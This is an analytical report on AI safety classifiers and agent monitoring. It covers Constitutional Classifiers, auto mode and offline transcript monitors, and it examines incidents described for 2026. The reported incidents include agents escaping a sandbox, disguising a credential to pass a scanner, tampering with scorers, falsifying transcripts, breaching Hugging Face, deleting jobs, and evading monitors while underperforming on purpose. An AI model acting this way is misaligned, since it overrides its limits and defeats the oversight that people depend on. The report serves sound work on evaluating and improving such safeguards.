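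In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop people from getting an assistant's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a written policy, again called a constitution, which lists kinds of content to block, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

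A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and another model adds simulated attacks. Sharma and colleagues mix in ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. They fine-tune one language model on this data to check prompts and another to check answers.

The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, which estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. It can't restart the answer later, so what matters is the highest score so far:

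pₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where sᵢ is the score after token i. Training starts with the individual scores and gradually shifts to this maximum. One stray high score is enough to stop a harmless answer. If each token had an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of producing one, the software would wrongly stop 0.5% of 500-token answers.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers were allowed to raise the false-positive rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

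### Two systems behind the 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with people and a more practical version with automated attacks. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitting 113 reports. None of the reported methods got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

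The practical version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, and it covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of attacks in a test set built from techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a different version, which was too strict to deploy. They never attacked the practical version, so their results don't directly show how well it resists attack.

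A software error made one report on the prototype seem to succeed completely by letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the automated grader rather than the classifiers. The grader was a language-model judge, and the bounty had made its score a target.

### What changed in the successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that worked because one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the answer. They replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so in the next version a classifier that needed less compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better one. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable, because each one only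 adds some computing time.

In the final version, a probe that reads the assistant's internal activity does the first screening. It adds almost no cost, since the assistant has already computed the numbers it uses. To keep stray scores from stopping harmless answers, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over neighboring tokens. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

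final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

On past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why combining the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks, since averaging helps most when the errors differ.

The table compares the four versions. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

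| Version | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Production requests refused | Testers' attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
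| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

If the old design added about 23.7% to the compute used, as in the 2025 tests, the final version adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues' final version refused 0.05% of requests, about a third fewer than the 0.073% refused by their own implementation of the old design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

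The gain in security is harder to judge because high-risk attacks are rare. If the final version were as vulnerable as the old design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one such attack in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half of the test questions and changed the payments partway through the series, so the campaigns aren't strictly comparable.

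Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. The bounty program didn't produce a comparably detailed universal attack on the third version either, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. One program's failure to find a universal attack is therefore limited evidence about what other attackers could find.

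### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

To change what a trained classifier blocks, a developer has to produce new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models that instead read a policy together with the content, reason about it and return a label. This lets a team change its policy quickly, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. The refund shop could add a rule about undisclosed vouchers and apply it to the next message.

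OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for nuanced subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, both models did better than the company's gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once. The test counted a result as correct only if every label was right. By that standard, a model that is right 95% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only 77%.

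But OpenAI cautions, according to TechInformed, that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks. Reasoning about every message also takes time and computing power. In their own comparison, Sharma and colleagues found that trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to do the same job. But Sonnet had no special training in applying policies, so gpt-oss-safeguard might do better.

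The choice of classifier can also depend on whether its verdicts are enforced or only observed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared a small classifier trained on a fixed list of permissions with Claude Haiku prompted with a few examples. The trained classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and Haiku in 11%, but Haiku granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need. The study favors the trained classifier when it only observes, since a wrong verdict then doesn't interrupt the task. Haiku suits systems that enforce the verdicts and need most tasks to finish.

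### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. Users approve 93% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes these decisions instead. It checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review.

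This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead it to approve a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was less accurate when it also received the explanations and the file and web page contents. When it received only the agent's commands, it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

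A model first makes a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the check flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
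|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

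An independent test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found much higher error rates across 128 scenarios, many of them ambiguous about what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of these actions were of kinds that auto mode doesn't send to its classifier, but even among the kinds it does send, it missed 70% of the unauthorized ones. The scenarios focused on consent, the classifier's known weakness, so these rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary work. But for a user who gives vague instructions, Anthropic's 17% may be too optimistic.

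After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. Three consecutive blocks, or twenty in total, stop the agent and bring in the user. The limit matters because Claude could use the reasons to find a version of the blocked action that passes, like the refund agent that keeps redrafting a denial.

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, and warns that careful reviewers may be less safe using it. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Careful reviewers therefore have to opt out of it.

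### Human attackers instead of training

If a classifier's score isn't part of an assistant's reward, training doesn't push the assistant towards the classifier's errors, but people still search for them. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final version of Constitutional Classifiers. Reinforcement learning with 256 answers per step makes that many attempts in fewer than 800 steps, and each step makes successful exploits more common.

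A human attack on a deployed classifier also affects fewer conversations than a policy's learned exploit of a reward model, which can spread to most of the policy's answers. The classifier can stay accurate for everyone who isn't using the attack. Attackers may also get worse answers. Two attacks on the old design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

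However, attackers choose what to ask for, and a single success can cause serious harm. They can also share a method that works, so others don't have to search for one. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring when a failure could help someone build a weapon than when it could produce a misleading refund message.

Developers could also reintroduce optimization pressure themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems might use the classifier's signals while the assistant generates a response. Depending on the design, this could make the assistant search for answers the classifier accepts, much as best-of-n sampling does.

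### Retraining after a failure

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

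Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the jailbreak as a failure of the model's main restriction. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only the "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. Weaker models could find the same software flaws, which supports Anthropic's view that this jailbreak did little harm. That doesn't rule out a more serious one, and Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully robust.

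Retraining can also make a classifier less strict. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous content but gives no figure for recall, so it is unclear how much more dangerous content the classifier now misses. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which makes false alarms less disruptive and a cautious threshold easier to accept.

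A fixed reward keeps rewarding the same error. When someone finds an error in a deployed classifier, the developer can correct it by retraining the classifier, and the assistant will not have learned from the error. If attackers need 60 days to find a new flaw after each repair and the developer needs 15 days to fix it, a working attack exists 20% of the time. Without retraining, the first attack would work indefinitely. Developers can also update a reward model during training, but they then have to reverse whatever the policy has already learned from the reward model's errors.

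Retraining helps only with failures that someone notices, and the fix may not extend far beyond those failures. Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence about variants. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by people.

### What deployment figures miss

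A company can measure its classifiers' costs, refusals and performance on known attacks, but not harm that nobody noticed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional monitor that prompts Claude to assess each conversation right after it answers. Since June 2026, the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the monitor only flags conversations for review and may miss deliberate evasion.

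At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment finds 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It probably finds less than 78% of all harmful conversations, because the two methods probably have trouble with many of the same ones. The 78% figure would apply to all harmful conversations if the stronger classifier's flags were all correct and the two methods made unrelated mistakes.

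Sometimes a classifier isn't running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A classifier that is off produces no refusals or false alarms, so counting those wouldn't reveal the gap. Harm can also be spread over many requests that look innocent separately, so Anthropic is testing monitoring across requests (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

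Even a count of blocked actions is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found a denial in roughly 10% of sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of containing a denial. Someone would have to check the blocked actions to find out whether blocking them was useful.

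Most of these classifiers are also narrow. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A narrow scope makes it easier to write clear rules and examples, although some cases remain ambiguous. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a blocked request for help applying for a grant to study how to make a virus more transmissible. The research could have been used for vaccines or weapons, and Anthropic was suspicious partly because the work was to take place at a military institute.

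Classifiers can also fail when developers apply them to a different kind of input from the one they were trained on. In *Parallax* (2026), an agent security system at its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained to recognize hostile instructions in text caused 14 of these errors, and it labelled ordinary file operations and emails as attacks with a confidence of 1.00.

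A weapons classifier wouldn't stop the refund agent from falsely telling a customer that the return window closed yesterday. Auto mode's default rules probably wouldn't either, because they focus on lost or leaked data, weakened security, untrusted services and unauthorized changes. The shop could write a policy against such lies and give it to a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, along with the order records. It would still have to measure how many lies the model catches, because low error rates on weapons or dangerous commands are weak evidence that a model can detect lies about refunds.

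## Monitors of AI agents and the incidents of 2026

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. The refund agent might ask a customer for a receipt, then a photo, then a clearer photo, until the return window closes. Every message is honest, and only someone who reads the whole exchange would notice the stalling. AI companies therefore have language models read transcripts of their agents' work, including the commands the agents run and often their written reasoning.

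### From a transcript to a decision

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), describes how companies monitor the agents their own staff use. A monitor reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers judge the flagged activity and decide how to respond. This monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first harmful action, but it may reveal a pattern before the damage grows.

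Monitoring can fail because no monitor covers the activity, because the monitor misjudges a transcript it reads, or because nobody acts on a correct flag. Only misjudgment is a fault of the value model. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of transcripts and flags 80% of the harmful ones it reads. A second filter keeps 75% of those flags, and reviewers act on 90% of the rest. The company then acts on 13.5% of all harmful transcripts (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9). If the monitor flagged every harmful transcript it read, this would rise to only 17%, whereas reading every transcript with the existing monitor would raise it to 54%.

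Monitoring coverage varies widely in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary, lists the share of internal traffic that Anthropic monitors. The last column below gives the chance that the monitor reads at least one of ten harmful actions, assuming it samples each one independently.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored | Chance of reading at least one of ten |
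|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output from common agent software | Output only | All | 100% |
| Other reasoning and output with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 40% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 94% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

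Sparse sampling can still measure common behavior. A 0.2% sample of a million transcripts would contain about 20 examples of something that happens in 1 of every 100 transcripts. But the sample would miss a single act of sabotage 499 times out of 500.

A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 transcripts a week to Anthropic's researchers. They can read that many carefully, but a filter that has to keep the number manageable may also discard real cases. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists further layers, such as security monitoring, checks on proposed code changes, and what employees happen to notice while using the models.

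### What the published detection rates leave out

Real sabotage is too rare to test a monitor on, so OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts of harmful behavior and count how many the monitor flags. GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the companies' monitoring from the published results. Anthropic reports the share of these synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, but later filters can discard some of the flagged attacks before a person sees them. In the example above, the monitor flags 80% of the attacks it reads, but only 60% reach a reviewer.

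OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches most harmful transcripts if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose 20 out of 100 harmful transcripts are obvious, and employees report ten of those. A monitor that catches only the 20 obvious ones would flag all ten that employees reported, while missing the other 80 harmful transcripts.

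GovAI recommends that companies publish how much of each kind of activity they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. The rates are of little use unless the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do.

People looking for weaknesses in a monitor can find more than a fixed set of attacks would reveal. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

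### Judges in audits before release

Companies also have judges grade test transcripts before they release a model. In the audits that Anthropic (2025) describes in a pilot risk report, an automated auditor follows short instructions to probe the model, and a judge with its own prompt grades the transcripts. An appendix to the report covers how early alignment evaluations influenced training. Such influence is one way an audit judge's scores can become an optimization target.

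Audits can use realistic work as well as invented conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The overview doesn't include how often human reviewers agreed with these flags, and the comparison depends on it. If Sol drew 100 flags and Astra drew 50, but 20 were correct for each, the judge would have caught the same number of cases of misbehavior by both models.

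Some evidence about how well AI systems read agent transcripts comes from an outside investigation of a security incident at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine and spent only six days on site. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A classifier that sorted messages from the agents under investigation was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick an automated scorer from attempts to alter logs that they merged the two categories. Confusing these categories matters less for a monitor, since it should flag both.

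Agreement with human reviewers is also an imperfect measure of a judge's accuracy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. Suppose a judge raises 100 flags, 80 of them correct, and reviewers dismiss the 20 incorrect flags along with 20 of the correct ones. Only 60% of the judge's flags would appear correct. To measure a judge properly, a company could have several people grade a random sample of transcripts, including unflagged ones, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

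Anthropic's reviewers were also short of time. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide on each flag. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month in April and found problems in over 10% of them. A more accurate judge would have helped by raising fewer false alarms, but it couldn't have fixed the environments.

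### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results publicly.

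In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and openly explained this in its reasoning and to the user. The scanner checked one action at a time, so it could miss what was obvious from the whole session. The block also helped the model find an attempt that would pass, as with a refund agent that redrafts a denial.

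OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, and gave users a better view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue. But the user probably wants the work finished, and approvals can become routine, as they did in Claude Code.

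OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The monitor would presumably have missed the command even if it had worked, so the harmless outcome doesn't make the miss minor.

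The replay is also limited evidence because OpenAI designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, gives no detection rates, and notes that the model didn't always repeat the original behavior. OpenAI reports observing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned. This is encouraging, but the finding depends partly on the same monitor detecting such behavior.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

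On July 20, 2026, the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server, which they began using to leave messages for one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

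OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how many chances the company had to notice.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Took over the package server and scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert about the scan | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
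| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert led responders to the takeover | Rebuilt the server, restricted access to it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | No alert that the report mentions | None |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

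OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the breach began on July 11, and four days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the delay as a failure to act on several warnings. The first alert came two weeks before the breach, and the responders who investigated it already knew that agents were using the server as a message board. But the leaders of incident response didn't yet understand how significant this was.

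ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent that scans a network can look as if it is doing its job. This helps explain the advice to continue the test. A learned judge could make the same mistake unless it was told which systems were off limits, so Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

These alerts came from tools that look for unusual network and account activity, not from value models that judge an agent's conduct. OpenAI used such models to monitor the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but its current chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running on these tests. The intrusion therefore involved both a gap in monitoring and a failure to act on alerts, so it is weak evidence about how accurate learned judges are.

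OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says, based on preliminary tests, that the reviewer that checks risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it received. OpenAI made both claims in hindsight and gives no false-positive rates. A page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which didn't happen after the alert in June.

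There is still good reason to think a monitor would have found plenty to flag. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI later reviewed old transcripts and found that the model behind most of the attack had cheated and probed systems outside the task more often as its training went on. Training had rewarded some of this behavior. A monitor that read the same transcripts during training could have revealed the trend before the model took any cybersecurity test.

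### A judge that the agents expected to face

The agents quickly figured out how to produce the "flags", the pieces of data that prove a successful attack in ExploitGym. They could have passed by submitting these, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on replacing the software they were supposed to attack, tampering with the scorer or falsifying their own transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

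As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Agents that pursue a high score can therefore target a judge before it has graded anything, if they expect its verdict to count. Keeping a monitor's output out of training doesn't fully prevent this, so the developer also has to avoid giving agents the impression that passing the monitor is part of the task.

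Falsified transcripts would undermine any monitor that relies on them, however good its judgment. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but both support keeping a log that the agent cannot change.

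The test also created much of the pressure to cheat. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wong and colleagues also found more cheating when their programming problems were harder. Removing impossible tasks would leave a monitor with fewer bad actions to catch. Using the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for Codex customers would have the same effect. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, they reduced attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate.

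### Faster alerts and a different default

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol. In the multi-stage system OpenAI describes, small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which cost more to run and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

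OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity likely violates a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would require them to justify continuing. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

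This makes false alarms more harmful, because each one the teams can't resolve stops legitimate work. ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 1,000 set off a highest-level false alarm, the teams would get dozens of pages from a single set of runs and might start dismissing them too quickly. The rule therefore depends on an accurate value model, even though the intrusion had other causes.

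### Activity without a monitor

Anthropic had a similar gap in coverage. In July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had run these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing transcripts until July 23. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed.

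Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents, but four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses one. If it caught only half of all such incidents, it would still have had about a 6% chance of finding all four.

Sometimes there is no transcript to search. ai.rud.is reports that an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, with no logging or offline monitoring. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

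A related problem occurred when 133 million contractor exchanges ran without Anthropic's biology classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting used to turn off blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers flagged. A separate check that each monitor was still producing records would have revealed the gap much sooner.

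Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. For its own tests, it has added a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs and ends the task without waiting for a person to respond to its alert.

Using the same classifier during training could teach the model to evade it, because a task that ends early may earn no reward. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion, but doesn't explain how. One option is to drop flagged attempts without penalizing them, as Wong and colleagues did with their probe.

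### Astra's reduced monitorability

A monitor can also become less accurate because the agent's reasoning reveals less. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's monitorability is lower than Sol's. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability is the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehavior. The card describes the decrease as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

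OpenAI tested Astra under normal conditions and while pushing it to evade monitoring. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests show that Astra can evade monitors when told to, but they don't show that it tends to do so unprompted. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

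How much this matters depends on the misconduct. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has to run commands, which a monitor can read even if the agent's reasoning is uninformative. But an agent that deliberately does badly on a test may leave only a wrong answer that looks the same as an honest mistake, giving even an excellent judge little evidence to use.

Astra's design may be part of the cause, as it reportedly leaves some of Astra's reasoning out of the visible text. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that earlier reporting had caused undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of this design.

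The decrease also makes the simulation with 54,000 tasks harder to interpret. As with the refund classifier whose flags dropped off after training, fewer flags could mean less misbehavior or lower recall. OpenAI thinks Astra is better aligned, and its other evaluations also found that Astra stays within its authorized scope more reliably than Sol. Reviewers could test this explanation directly by checking what Astra did to files and systems in a random sample of unflagged tasks.
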